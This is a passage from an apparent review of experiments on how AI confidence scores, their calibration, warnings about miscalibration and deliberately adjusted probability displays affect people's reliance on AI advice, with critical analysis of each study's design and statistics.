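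The researchers then asked whether the AI had seemed unconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only about a quarter of the people with a miscalibrated AI chose the right description, fewer than the third expected from guessing. Most people apparently assumed that the scores were about right. They had almost no way to tell, because without feedback they could compare the AI's answers only with their own. Even with feedback, they would have learned little from ten practice photographs, because the share of correct answers from an AI that is right 70% of the time typically varies by about 14 percentage points over ten attempts.

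Calibration should matter most in this situation, because these users had no record they could use to correct the scores themselves. Real users of a medical or legal system may be in a similar position if they find out months later, or never, whether its answers were right. *Learning to Trust* (2026) examines the opposite case, in which people see the outcome of every trial.

### Telling people that the scores are wrong

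If people can't detect miscalibration, developers could warn them about it. The second experiment tested such warnings with another 126 people. Before the practice photographs, participants spent at least ten seconds reading whether their AI was unconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, with a numerical example. They also received feedback on each practice answer and learnt the AI's overall accuracy at the end of the practice. They again received no feedback on the 30 main photographs.

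| Average stated confidence | Adoption rate | Wrong answers corrected, per 100 photos | Correct answers lost, per 100 photos | Gain in accuracy (points) | Trust in predictions (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 44.9% | 13.8 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 4.42 |
| 70% (calibrated) | 58.8% | 19.1 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 5.01 |
| 80% (overconfident) | 46.1% | 13.7 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 4.42 |

About three-quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI now described it correctly, but they did hardly any better than the uninformed participants in the first experiment. With the overconfident AI, people avoided about six losses per 100 photographs but missed about five corrections, so they gained less than one point overall.

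Judging by the calibrated groups, a warning that led people to mentally lower an overconfident AI's scores by ten points, or to raise an underconfident AI's scores, should have resulted in them adopting its answers about 57% to 59% of the time. Warning people about overconfidence reduced adoption to 46%, which means they corrected too much. Adoption among people warned about underconfidence stayed at 45%, not significantly above the uninformed group, so they made almost no correction.

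The numerical examples might explain part of this, because they described gaps of 20 points when the real gap was 10. Someone who took 20 points off an average score of 80% would treat it as 60%, and in the first experiment people who saw scores averaging 60% adopted the AI's answers about 40% of the time. But this doesn't explain the result for the underconfident AI, because adding 20 points should have raised adoption towards 70%.

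General distrust explains the results in both groups better. After the warning, trust in the AI's predictions was more than half a point lower in both miscalibrated groups than in the first experiment. This was the wrong reaction to the underconfident AI, since the warning meant that its answers were better than its confidence scores implied. The researchers suggest that people judge software by social rules, taking overconfidence for arrogance and low confidence for a lack of skill. The word "unconfident" may also have sounded like a criticism.

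Reported trust and behaviour changed together in this experiment, unlike in the first. A warning, like a trust questionnaire, concerns the whole system. The comparison with uninformed participants is weakened by being across two separate experiments, although the calibrated groups in both behaved almost identically, which suggests that the participants were similar. The warning also came with feedback, so the experiment can't show which of the two lowered trust.

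The researchers still recommend telling users when an AI is miscalibrated, and add that designers then need to restore trust in its predictions. When the scores are consistently off by ten points, correcting them seems easier, because developers who know enough to write the warning can also make the correction. A warning is more useful when developers suspect a problem but can't measure it, for example after a hospital starts to use a model on new kinds of patients. An instruction such as "read 80% as 70%" might work better than a label, but the researchers did not test one.

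### Confident and hesitant answers to logic puzzles

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger difference. The researchers gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer, labelled as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their own. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone had been right on about 26%.

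The researchers called the AI's answer calibrated if it was correct with high confidence or wrong with low confidence (eight puzzles), and miscalibrated if it was wrong with high confidence or correct with low confidence (seven puzzles). The answers to the other five puzzles came with medium confidence. Seeing the AI's advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones (0 to 4).

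Fregosi and colleagues conclude that AI systems need properly calibrated confidence. The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because a single answer can't be calibrated or miscalibrated. Suppose a perfectly calibrated AI gives 50 answers with 90% confidence and 50 with 30% confidence. By the rule used in the puzzle study, its answers would fall into these groups:

| Stated confidence | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
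|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 "calibrated" | 5 "miscalibrated" |
| 30% | 15 "miscalibrated" | 35 "calibrated" |

An AI with an ECE of zero could still have 20 of its 100 answers count as miscalibrated. Conversely, an AI that states 70% on every answer it gets right and 30% on every answer it gets wrong has an ECE of 0.30, yet all its answers would count as calibrated. The study's verbal labels also make calibration impossible to check, because "highly confident" doesn't correspond to a specific accuracy.

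The rule also builds much of the result into the design. A hypothetical participant gets 26% of the puzzles right alone, accepts every high-confidence answer and ignores every low-confidence one. If half the answers in each group come with high confidence, every answer this person accepts in the calibrated group is correct, so accuracy rises from 26% to 100% on half the puzzles and stays the same on the rest, an average gain of 37 points. In the miscalibrated group, every accepted answer is wrong, and average accuracy falls by 13 points. A participant who accepted every answer regardless of confidence would gain 24 points in both groups.

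The gap between the two groups therefore measures how much people use the confidence labels. It would be 50 points if people always followed the labels and zero if they ignored them. The observed gap was 18 points, so on these assumptions the labels influenced people, but people didn't always follow them.

The paper's bias measures show the same overlap between confidence and calibration. Its measure of automation bias covers cases in which a participant starts with the right answer and the AI is wrong. A value of 1 means that participants give up their answer as often as they keep it. When the AI is wrong, its low-confidence answers count as calibrated and its high-confidence answers count as miscalibrated. The paper therefore reports 0.14 for both low-confidence and calibrated answers, and 0.46 for both high-confidence and miscalibrated answers. The apparent effect of calibration on automation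 bias is the same as the effect of confidence.

A second measure covers the opposite case, in which the participant is wrong and the AI is right. A value of 1 means that people reject the correct answer as often as they accept it, and higher values mean that they reject it more often. The value was about 0.5 when the AI expressed high confidence and about 6 when it expressed low confidence. People who had failed to solve a puzzle usually accepted the AI's correct answer in the first case but rejected it in the second. This is good evidence that expressing low confidence in a correct answer makes people reject help they need.

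### A result about discrimination

The puzzle experiment is more informative as a study of discrimination. The AI's confidence was higher for every right answer than for any wrong one in the eight calibrated cases, and lower in the seven miscalibrated cases. Participants gained a lot in the calibrated cases and almost nothing in the miscalibrated ones. The paper likens its miscalibrated scores to poor metacognitive sensitivity, psychologists' term for confidence that fails to distinguish one's right answers from one's wrong ones.

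Recalibration can't improve discrimination, so turning the "miscalibrated" puzzles into "calibrated" ones would take a model that is better at recognising its own mistakes. Recalibration alone therefore shouldn't be expected to produce the 20-point gain.

Even as a study of discrimination, the experiment has limits. Everyone solved the same puzzles in the same order, and each puzzle always came with the same advice and label, so some of the difference could come from the puzzles themselves, as Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge. Wrong advice drew people away from correct answers less often when it came with medium confidence (0.07) than with low confidence (0.14). People guided only by the labels should have resisted the low-confidence advice most. Differences between the puzzles might explain this, but the confidence intervals overlap, so it may be chance. The narrow interval around the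 20-point gain reflects the large number of participants, but the result still comes from eight puzzles.

Participants also rated how useful they found the advice on each puzzle, from 1 to 4. The average was 2.21 for calibrated answers and 2.09 for miscalibrated ones. The researchers suggest that people sensed the match between confidence and correctness without being told of it. A simpler possible explanation is that the calibrated group saw a slightly larger share of high-confidence answers, which people found more useful (2.48) than low-confidence ones (1.87). Anyone could check this with the researchers' published data by comparing the ratings of correct and wrong answers that had the same confidence label.

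### What the two designs can show

The city-photograph experiment is the better test of calibration. It randomly assigned people to AIs with the same accuracy but different average confidence, so the differences in people's adoption and accuracy very probably come from the scores. The puzzle experiment compared different questions answered by the same people, and its AI was right on some and wrong on others. Removing a ten-point bias in the city-photograph experiment raised accuracy by about five points. The 18-point gap in the puzzle experiment is larger, but it compares scores that are always high when the AI is right and low when it is wrong with scores that always do the reverse, a contrast no real system would produce.

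In the city experiment, an AI counts as well calibrated if its average confidence equals its average accuracy. An AI could meet that standard even if its 80% answers were right no more often than its 60% answers. The experiment therefore tests the effect of general overconfidence or underconfidence, but provides little evidence about the effect of scores that are too high in some cases and too low in others.

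A better design would give all participants the same questions and AI answers, and vary the calibration and discrimination of the confidence scores separately. If calibration helps only by setting the right general level of reliance, shifting all the scores should change how often people switch to the AI's answer without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Better discrimination should improve that ability even if the average score is too high or too low.

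The city result also conflicts with the speed-dating study, where much larger differences in confidence barely changed people's behaviour. The most likely reason is that the speed-dating participants saw an accuracy figure for the model beside every prediction, while the first group of city participants had only the confidence scores. If so, miscalibrated scores do the most harm when users have no other evidence of how good the system is. The tasks and participants also differed, so this explanation remains a guess until someone varies both the accuracy figure and the calibration in one experiment.

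### Other comparisons

None of the newer studies closely replicates either main result, but some bear on the same question. In *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms*, 130 people monitored a model that sorted images. They performed better with a version whose confidence matched its accuracy more closely than with one that was highly confident whether it was right or wrong. This supports the general finding with a different task and different researchers. But a model that is always highly confident is poorly calibrated and also fails to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, so the experiment can't show whether calibration or discrimination made the difference.

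In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to the AI's answer. Explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. Such explanations give people something to check, whereas participants in the city-photograph study saw only a percentage. Calibrated scores may therefore help less in systems that also show their evidence.

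All of these experiments used artificial scores or compared very different displays. Nizri and colleagues instead showed people the raw and recalibrated probabilities from the same trained model, which is closer to the choice a developer faces.

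## Experiments that adjust probabilities to how people read them

### Probability weighting

Recalibration makes a stated probability match how often the event happens, but people may still not treat an 80% chance as 80%. According to prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of risky choice, people give small probabilities too much weight in their decisions and large ones too little. This is one explanation of why people buy lottery tickets and why they will pay more to raise a chance from 95% to 100% than from 50% to 55%. Nizri and colleagues therefore tested recalibrated probabilities with and without a correction for this weighting.

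They describe the weighting with a standard formula:

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

Here *p* is the stated probability and *w*(*p*) is the weight it carries in a decision. The parameter γ sets the strength of the distortion. The weight equals the probability when γ is 1, and smaller values of γ distort it more. The researchers used 0.71, which an international survey had found for people in the United States. At that value, an 80% chance carries a weight of about 68%, and a 10% chance carries a weight of about 17%.

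The correction applies the formula in reverse. If people treat 90% as roughly 80%, a designer who wants them to act on an 80% chance can show them 90%. The formula has no simple inverse, so Nizri and colleagues use an approximation:

$$w^{-1}(p) \approx \frac{p^{1/\gamma}}{\left(p^{1/\gamma} + (1-p)^{1/\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

With γ at 0.71, 1/γ is about 1.41. For a calibrated probability of 80%, raising 0.8 and 0.2 to the power 1.41 gives 0.730 and 0.104. Their sum, 0.834, raised to the same power is 0.774, and 0.730 / 0.774 is 0.94. The screen therefore shows 94% for a day with an 80% chance of rain. The table gives more values, calculated from the two formulas.

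| Calibrated probability | Its weight if shown unchanged | Shown after the correction | Shown by an exact inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 25% | 13% | 14% |
| 50% | 46% | 56% | 56% |
| 80% | 68% | 94% | 91% |
| 90% | 79% | 99.8% | 97% |

The paper reports that the approximation is off by less than one percentage point on average. But the errors are larger at the top of the scale, and above about 91% the formula gives numbers over 100%, which a display would have to cap. The corrected numbers are therefore more extreme than they should be under the theory.

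The adjusted probabilities also depend on which event's probability is shown. An 80% chance of rain becomes 94%, but the same forecast worded as a 20% chance of a dry day becomes 13%, which implies an 87% chance of rain.

It is also unclear whether the correction fixes a misreading. Researchers usually estimate these weights from people's choices between gambles for money, and Kahneman and Tversky did not regard them as beliefs. Someone can know that 80% means four times in five and still prefer a smaller sum for certain. Nizri and colleagues treat the weight as the probability that people perceive, but they never asked participants what they perceived. Prospect theory also allows different values of γ for gains and losses, while the correction uses one value for both tasks. Nizri and colleagues acknowledge that this value comes from a general survey and may not suit rain or loans.

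### Five displays in two tasks

Nizri and colleagues trained one neural network on about ten years of Australian weather records and another on 255,347 loans. Each participant saw one of five displays:

- the network's raw probabilities
- the recalibrated probabilities
- the recalibrated probabilities with the correction
- the raw probabilities with the correction
- probabilities like those in the third display, followed by outcomes chosen at random

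The rain task had 30 people for each display and the loan task had 35, all recruited in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person worked through 20 scenarios. In the rain task, participants imagined planning an outdoor activity in a place and season where it rains on about half of all days. They saw only the forecast and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel. In the loan task, participants acted as loan officers. They read about the borrower and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to approve the loan. They then saw the predicted chance of repayment and could revise their rating.

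After each scenario, participants learnt the outcome, had to recall it along with the prediction, and rated their trust in the model from 1 to 7. The researchers measured trust behaviourally by correlating each participant's ratings of the action with the model's predictions.

Recalibration alone changed neither measure noticeably. Compared with the raw probabilities, it gave a slightly higher correlation in the rain task and a slightly lower one in the loan task. Adding the correction to the recalibrated probabilities produced the highest correlation in both tasks. It was significantly higher than with any other display, except for the corrected raw probabilities in the loan task.

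Stated trust did not show the same pattern. It did not differ significantly between the four displays with real outcomes, nor did it change significantly from the first scenario to the last. Trust was lowest when the outcomes were random, which suggests that the trust question was sensitive enough to pick up the effect of a forecast with no connection to the weather, but not the much smaller differences between the other displays.

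### Why recalibration may have seemed to do nothing

Nizri and colleagues conclude in their 2026 extended abstract that calibrating a model does not necessarily lead people to base their decisions on it. Their experiment is weak evidence for this because recalibration lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by only 0.08 in the rain task and 0.06 in the loan task. The typical forecast therefore moved by about six to eight percentage points, which is too small a change for anyone to notice reliably from 20 outcomes.

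The groups were also small, with 30 or 35 people in each. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations and would often have missed a smaller one. In the city-photograph experiment, where scores were ten points too high or too low, miscalibration changed how often people adopted the AI's answers by about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. The rain and loan experiments could easily have missed an effect of that size.

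Even a much larger sample might not have helped, because a correlation can stay the same when behaviour changes. Suppose Kavita's likelihood of cancelling always equals the stated chance of rain. When the overconfident forecaster's 10% and 90% are changed to 30% and 70%, her likelihood of cancelling rises from 10% to 30% on the driest days and falls from 90% to 70% on the wettest. The correlation between the forecast and her likelihood of cancelling is still 1.

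The researchers could test whether recalibration changed decisions by comparing how people with different displays responded to the same underlying forecast. For example, if the raw network's probability for a day was 90% and the recalibrated one was 75%, they could compare the average cancellation ratings for that day between people who saw each number.

### Other explanations for the effect of the correction

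The correction spreads out the displayed probabilities. If forecasts of 20%, 50% and 80% are equally common, it increases their standard deviation from 24 to 33 percentage points. This wider spread could raise the correlation even if people read every number at face value.

Nizri and colleagues included the display with random outcomes to rule out the numbers alone as the cause of the effect. The correlation was significantly lower for this display than for the same kind of numbers with real outcomes, which shows that people rely less on forecasts that keep turning out wrong. But both groups saw the same wide range of numbers, so comparing them cannot show how much the range matters. Testing that would require another group that sees real outcomes and equally spread-out numbers that don't follow the prospect-theory formula.

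The results for the raw probabilities only partly fit this explanation. Correcting them raised the correlation significantly in the rain task, even though they were not calibrated, but had almost no effect in the loan task. If the raw loan probabilities were already close to 0% or 100%, the correction could not have spread them much further, but the paper doesn't report the range of the displayed numbers.

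A higher correlation also doesn't mean better decisions. In the loan task, participants who gave a rating of 5 gained ten cents if the borrower repaid and lost ten cents if the borrower defaulted. A rating of 4 gained or lost five cents, and a rating of 3 paid nothing. Ratings of 1 and 2 gained ten and five cents if the borrower defaulted, and lost the same amounts if the borrower repaid. If the chance of repayment is 60%, a rating of 5 earns two cents on average and a rating of 4 earns one. Participants therefore earn the most on average by choosing 5 whenever repayment is more likely than not, and 1 whenever it is less likely. Their ratings will correlate less with the forecasts than if they matched each rating to the probability, but they will earn more.

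With a model that is right about 81% of the time, this strategy would earn about $1.22 over 20 loans. The average bonus was $0.31. Some of the shortfall was unavoidable, because a fifth of the participants saw random outcomes, but most people evidently did much worse than they could have. The paper does not compare bonuses across displays. That comparison would test the correction better than the correlation does, because it would show whether the corrected numbers helped people make money.

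### An AI that looks more confident than it is

In an earlier study, *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) measured whether altered probabilities made people's answers more accurate. They collected data on how people respond to advice and searched for the way of displaying probabilities that would help people most, rather than starting from a general theory of how people weigh probabilities.

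Each participant did one of four tasks, answering 32 questions with two possible answers each. They identified the period of a painting or the city in a photograph, detected sarcasm in Reddit posts, or guessed a person's income level from census data. They answered by moving a pointer along a scale that ran from certainty in one answer to certainty in the other. The advice then appeared as a mark on the same scale, and they could move the pointer again. Greater confidence earned them more money if the answer was correct and less if it was wrong. Participants did not learn which answers were right.

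The "AI" was really the average answer of earlier participants, although its confidence was fairly well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074. From the responses of 246 people, the researchers trained one small neural network to predict whether a person would move the pointer after seeing the advice, and another to predict how far. People moved it about half the time. The researchers then chose a transformation of the AI's confidence that led to the best final answers according to these networks:

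$$g(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\operatorname{sign}(A)\,(\alpha |A| + \beta)}}$$

*A* is the original probability expressed as log-odds, which are positive above 50% and negative below it. The parameter β sets a minimum confidence, and α sets how quickly the displayed confidence rises. If both are 1, for example, 60% becomes 80% and 80% becomes 92%. This transformation never changes which answer the AI appears to favour, unlike the prospect-theory correction, which turns 50% into 56%.

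In the main test, 50 people in the United States worked on each task, and about half saw the exaggerated confidence. On nearly all the tasks, their accuracy improved more after advice than that of people who saw the original confidence. In the United Kingdom, 50 new participants worked on each of two tasks. Final accuracy was higher for those who saw the exaggerated confidence, by 8.5 percentage points on paintings and 1.7 points on cities. The overall difference in accuracy was statistically significant across the two countries combined (*p* = 0.009).

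The size of the benefit is uncertain because each group had only about 25 people, so some groups will have been better at the task before they saw any advice. In an additional experiment on paintings, the groups' accuracy before advice ranged from 63% to 70%. If the UK figures compare final accuracy without adjusting for such differences, part of the 8.5 points could be due to chance.

### Why the exaggeration helped

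An appendix to *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* describes an additional experiment that suggests why exaggerated confidence worked. It used two displays that showed the same confidence for every answer. One always put the AI's mark halfway between the middle of the scale and the end, and the other put it almost at the end. Neither let people tell strong advice from weak.

| Confidence shown | People | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Gain (points) | Gain adjusted for first answers |
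|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25 | 69.0% | 79.2% | 10.2 | 19.0 |
| Exaggerated | 28 | 69.9% | 82.7% | 12.8 | 28.5 |
| Always moderate | 23 | 63.2% | 79.8% | 16.6 | 26.5 |
| Always nearly certain | 24 | 70.3% | 81.5% | 11.2 | 29.1 |

The adjusted gains are larger because the researchers grouped the first answers by position on the scale and gave every group equal weight, however few answers it contained. By that measure, an AI that was always nearly certain helped people as much as the optimised display did. The groups are too small to rank the displays, but apparently getting people to follow the AI more was enough to produce the gains, even without telling them the odds more clearly.

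Switching to the AI's answer was a good idea on these questions because the AI was much more accurate than the participants. On paintings, it was right 90% of the time, compared with 64% for people on their own. If the AI's mistakes were independent of the participants', it would be right in about five of every six disagreements. Participants who always accepted its answer would have been 90% accurate, more than any group achieved.

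The difference in accuracy also helps explain why exaggerated confidence did harm in the city-photograph experiment, where the AI was right 70% of the time and people 65%. Assuming again that mistakes were independent, switching to the AI's answer in every disagreement would correct about five answers for every four it spoiled. The additional switches by people who were already fairly sure of their answers probably had a worse ratio. For an expert who is more accurate than the AI, exaggerating the AI's confidence could easily reduce accuracy.

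Nalisnick and colleagues cite the study as evidence that calibrated confidence does not improve assistance in practice, and suggest that calibration fell short because it left out information only the user had. This is possible, but these participants had little such information, because the AI's answers came from other people who had seen the same paintings, photographs and text. The AI's higher accuracy is a simpler explanation, and it also accounts for the larger gains on paintings and cities, where the AI's advice was most accurate.

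Vodrahalli and colleagues also show that exaggerating the advice's confidence is not always the best adjustment. Suppose a person follows advice only if its stated confidence is at least ten points above their own. Someone who is 75% sure of an answer would ignore contrary advice that is 80% likely to be right, but would follow it if the display said 86%. If the advice were only 52% likely to be right, however, raising its stated confidence enough to persuade them would do more harm than good. The ideal display therefore depends on the user's own answer and how accurate it is, but the experiment used the same transformation for everyone.

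### Realigning a calibrated AI

A display can take account of the user's own confidence and still show the correct odds. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested this with a card game, following their earlier theorem about scores that contradict a user's judgement. In each of 24 rounds, the 703 participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards. They stated how confident they were that a card drawn at random from the pile would be red, and guessed its colour. They then saw the AI's probability, could revise their guess, and gained or lost a point. Each point they had at the end was worth £0.12.

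The AI was calibrated by design. Each probability it gave applied to two kinds of pile, one with somewhat more red cards than the probability suggested and one with somewhat fewer. The researchers varied how well the AI's confidence fitted the players' by choosing which cards the players saw. One group saw a random sample. A second saw samples that exaggerated the pile's difference from the AI's probability, with extra red cards when the pile was redder than that probability suggested. A third saw samples that pointed the other way, so these players tended to be less confident in red when red was more likely. The fourth saw the same kinds of cards as the third, but with adjusted AI probabilities.

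The researchers used multicalibration to adjust the AI, drawing on data from 302 other players to recalibrate it separately for people whose confidence in red was very low, low, high or very high. The table gives the maximum alignment error, the α from the earlier alignment condition, so zero would mean perfect alignment.

| Cards shown to players | AI's probabilities | Maximum alignment error | ECE |
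|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Original | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Exaggerated the difference from the AI's number | Original | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Pointed the other way | Original | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Pointed the other way | Realigned | 0.12 | 0.033 |

Among the first three groups, the AI with the worst alignment also had the lowest ECE, so anyone choosing by this usual test of calibration would have chosen the wrong AI. Players who started with the wrong colour were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end with the better guess if they were in either of the two better-aligned groups than if they were in the worst-aligned group.

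But these groups also saw different evidence, so their results don't show how much a better display would help. Players in the second group received stronger help from the AI on the rounds they were getting wrong. For example, when 60% of a pile was red, the biased sampling showed the second group mostly black cards only if the AI's probability of red was above 60%, which strongly contradicted the player's mistake. It showed the third group mostly black cards only if that probability was below 60%, so the AI might have given 54% or even favoured black.

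The third and fourth groups are easier to compare because only the AI's numbers differed. Realignment made players about two percentage points more likely to finish with the better guess, whether they had started with the right colour or the wrong one. The evidence was strong for players who had started with the right colour, but the odds in favour of any improvement were only about 2.6 to 1 for the others.

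The gain was only two points, but realignment removed less than half of the alignment error. The researchers expect more data or finer adjustments to have a larger effect. The game also gave calibration little chance to cause the problem that the theorem describes. If players always became more willing to guess red as either number rose, their best possible results were almost the same in every group. The third group's poor results were therefore mostly due to something else, perhaps that players had not worked out how to combine the two numbers.

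*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why learning to use an AI's probabilities might be harder without alignment. The card game had four levels of player confidence and 12 AI probabilities, which make 48 combinations. If the player's confidence and the AI's probabilities are poorly aligned, the player may need to learn the best guess for each combination separately. With perfect alignment, the player only needs to learn four cut-offs, one for each level of confidence, and guess red whenever the AI's probability is above the relevant one. The researchers tested learning algorithms on data from the card game and from the study by Vodrahalli and colleagues, and found that assuming alignment could help even when it was imperfect. They did not test whether people learn this way.

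### The objection to misstating the odds

Realignment and exaggeration both adapt a display to its users, but only realignment is meant to keep the probabilities calibrated. When a realigned display shows 80%, the event should happen about 80% of the time for users with that level of confidence. The prospect-theory correction shows 94% for events that happen 80% of the time. If calibrated forecasts of 20%, 50% and 80% were equally common, the correction would give them an ECE of 0.09, about the same as the rain network's before recalibration.

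The argument for altering the displayed probabilities anyway is that people act on what a number means to them. Suppose someone should act whenever an event is more than 75% likely. If an 80% chance feels like 68% to them, they will wrongly hold back when shown the accurate figure. Showing 94% instead, which feels like about 85%, would lead them to act. Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest that a modified confidence score can nudge people who don't fully absorb what 70% means.

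The argument for adjusting the displayed probability holds only if people misread the original number. If they understand it and are just cautious, as prospect theory allows, the adjusted display overrides their preference by giving them false information. Comparing it to a nudge is therefore generous, because a nudge such as a default option does not change the facts people are given.

An altered number can also mislead someone who reads it correctly. Suppose a lender earns 10 on a repaid loan and loses 90 on a default, so lending is profitable only if the chance of repayment is above 90%. If the true chance is 80% but the display shows 94%, a lender who takes the number literally will approve the loan and lose 10 on average. A correction based on the average American cannot suit both this lender and one who discounts high probabilities. The same number may also go to a colleague, a customer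 or another computer program.

The correction may stop working once people know about it. Someone who learns that "94%" stands for 80% can convert it back, and then 80% feels like 68% again. People may also overreact. In the city-photograph experiments in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), participants who had been warned about an overconfident AI adopted its answers much less often than they should have. Users may notice the exaggeration even without a warning, because over 50 forecasts of "94%" they would expect about three misses and see about ten. The participants in Vodrahalli and colleagues' study had no such feedback, and those in the rain and loan tasks saw only 20 outcomes. None of these experiments tested whether the benefit would last.

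Adjusting the probabilities may also harm people's judgement of themselves. Li and colleagues found that people's calibration got worse when their self-confidence rose towards an AI's and away from their own accuracy, so an AI that exaggerates its certainty may leave its users overconfident too. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, novices who practised with the display that understated the model's certainty were better calibrated when they later worked alone. The distortion that helps people follow a very accurate AI may therefore be the wrong one for teaching them to judge cases themselves.

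Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their AI could mislead users and say the method is unsuitable for practical use. Li, Yang and colleagues warn that a company could use the same techniques to steer people into choices that harm them, particularly when it has an interest in the outcome. They ask whether developers should have to match confidence strictly to accuracy or whether well-meant adjustments should be allowed, and call for an industry standard.

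*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* states that its favourable result for a miscalibrated display "does not license covertly misreporting model uncertainty", and proposes that users should always be able to see the calibrated probability. Under its proposal, designers may add a second signal to help people learn or decide, as long as they say what it is for. In the rain task, for example, the screen could show the calibrated 80% and add that moving indoors has the lower expected loss for that user. This might correct people's underreaction to high probabilities without misstating the probabilities, but none of the experiments compared such a recommendation with an altered number.

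## What people learn from repeated experience with confidence scores

People who see how an AI's predictions turn out may learn to correct its probabilities for themselves, as the farmer did with the overconfident forecaster. Developers would then have less reason to recalibrate the probabilities or adapt them to how people read them. Most of the experiments described so far could not test this, because participants received no feedback or saw only 20 outcomes. In theory, the advantage of calibrated scores should shrink as people learn.

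### Fifty judgements about an AI

ZhaoBin Li and Mark Steyvers tested this in *Learning to Trust* with 200 people recruited online. On each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for one second. They then saw the AI's pick for the most common colour and its confidence score, rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right, found out immediately, and earned one cent for each correct judgement. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could beat chance only by learning what the scores meant.

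The AI was "right" half the time in every group, but its confidence followed one of four patterns. The median scores in the table are calculated from the published settings.

| Pattern | Median score when right | Median score when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
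| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People with the overconfident AI did worse than the standard group at first because they accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the last ten trials, they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its correct ones, and were doing as well as the standard group.

The reversed pattern was much harder, because a higher score meant that the AI was less likely to be right. People did worse than chance at first. They averaged 69% accuracy by the end, but 44% of them got no more than 60% of the last 20 trials right, and Li and Steyvers count these people as not having learnt. In the other groups, the share who fell short was below 15%. The cut-off is rough, since someone guessing at random would score above 60% about 13% of the time.

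### Unbiased scores that were not calibrated

None of the four patterns was calibrated, including the "standard" one. The researchers generated the scores as log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), from two bell curves, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. The curves had a standard deviation of 0.5 and centres two units apart. With two curves of equal width, the true log-odds follow a straight line whose slope is the distance between the centres divided by the variance, here 2/0.25. For the standard pattern, this gives

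$$\text{true log-odds} = 8 \times \text{stated log-odds}$$

A score of 60% has log-odds of 0.41, so the true log-odds were about 3.2, a 96% chance of being right. The next table shows how often the AI was right at some of the scores participants saw, calculated from the same settings and allowing for rounding.

| Score shown | Standard | Overconfident | Underconfident | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
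| 30% | under 1% | under 1% | 74% | over 99% |
| 40% | 4% | under 1% | 99% | 96% |
| 60% | 96% | 1% | over 99% | 4% |
| 70% | over 99% | 26% | over 99% | under 1% |
| 80% | over 99% | 95% | over 99% | under 1% |

The standard scores are unbiased only in that their average matches the AI's 50% accuracy. Individual scores are much too close to 50%, and their expected calibration error (ECE) is about 0.25, worse than the 0.165 that Guo and colleagues measured in their image classifier. Even the overconfident pattern was overconfident only on average, because predictions scored at 80% were right 95% of the time.

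The experiment had no calibrated group, so it can't show how much calibration would have helped. A calibrated version of this AI would have shown numbers near 0% or 100% on almost every trial, and anyone who took them literally would have been correct about 97% of the time from the start.

People in the standard group could also have reached 97% immediately by accepting every answer with a score above 50%, but they began at 62% and accepted nearly half of the AI's wrong answers. They may have been relying on their own impression of the dots, which was useless in this task. Their improvement therefore probably came partly from learning to ignore the dots and look at the score. The standard group improved by 24 percentage points with no bias to correct, so the overconfident group's gain of 32 points overstates how much bias people corrected.

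### A straight line in log-odds

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a model in which people convert the AI's stated confidence, *c*, into their own belief that it is right, *v*:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The intercept *b* is baseline trust, and a person with a higher *b* is more inclined to believe the AI at every score. The slope *w* is sensitivity to confidence, or how strongly the person responds to differences between scores. Someone who takes every score at face value has a *b* of 0 and a *w* of 1.

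After each trial the person compares the belief with the outcome *g*, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts both numbers in proportion to the surprise:

$$b_{\text{new}} = b + \alpha_b\,(g - v), \qquad w_{\text{new}} = w + \alpha_w\,(g - v)\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists first used to explain conditioning. The learning rates α determine how much one surprise changes each number, and they can differ between right and wrong answers.

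Suppose Lena is in the overconfident group and starts with *b* and *w* both at 0.6, close to the fitted averages. The AI gives an answer with 80% confidence, which has log-odds of 1.39. Her own log-odds are 0.6 + 0.6 × 1.39 = 1.43, so she thinks the answer is 81% likely to be right. It turns out to be wrong, a surprise of −0.81. After a wrong answer, the fitted learning rates for this group are 0.46 for baseline trust and 0.05 for sensitivity, so

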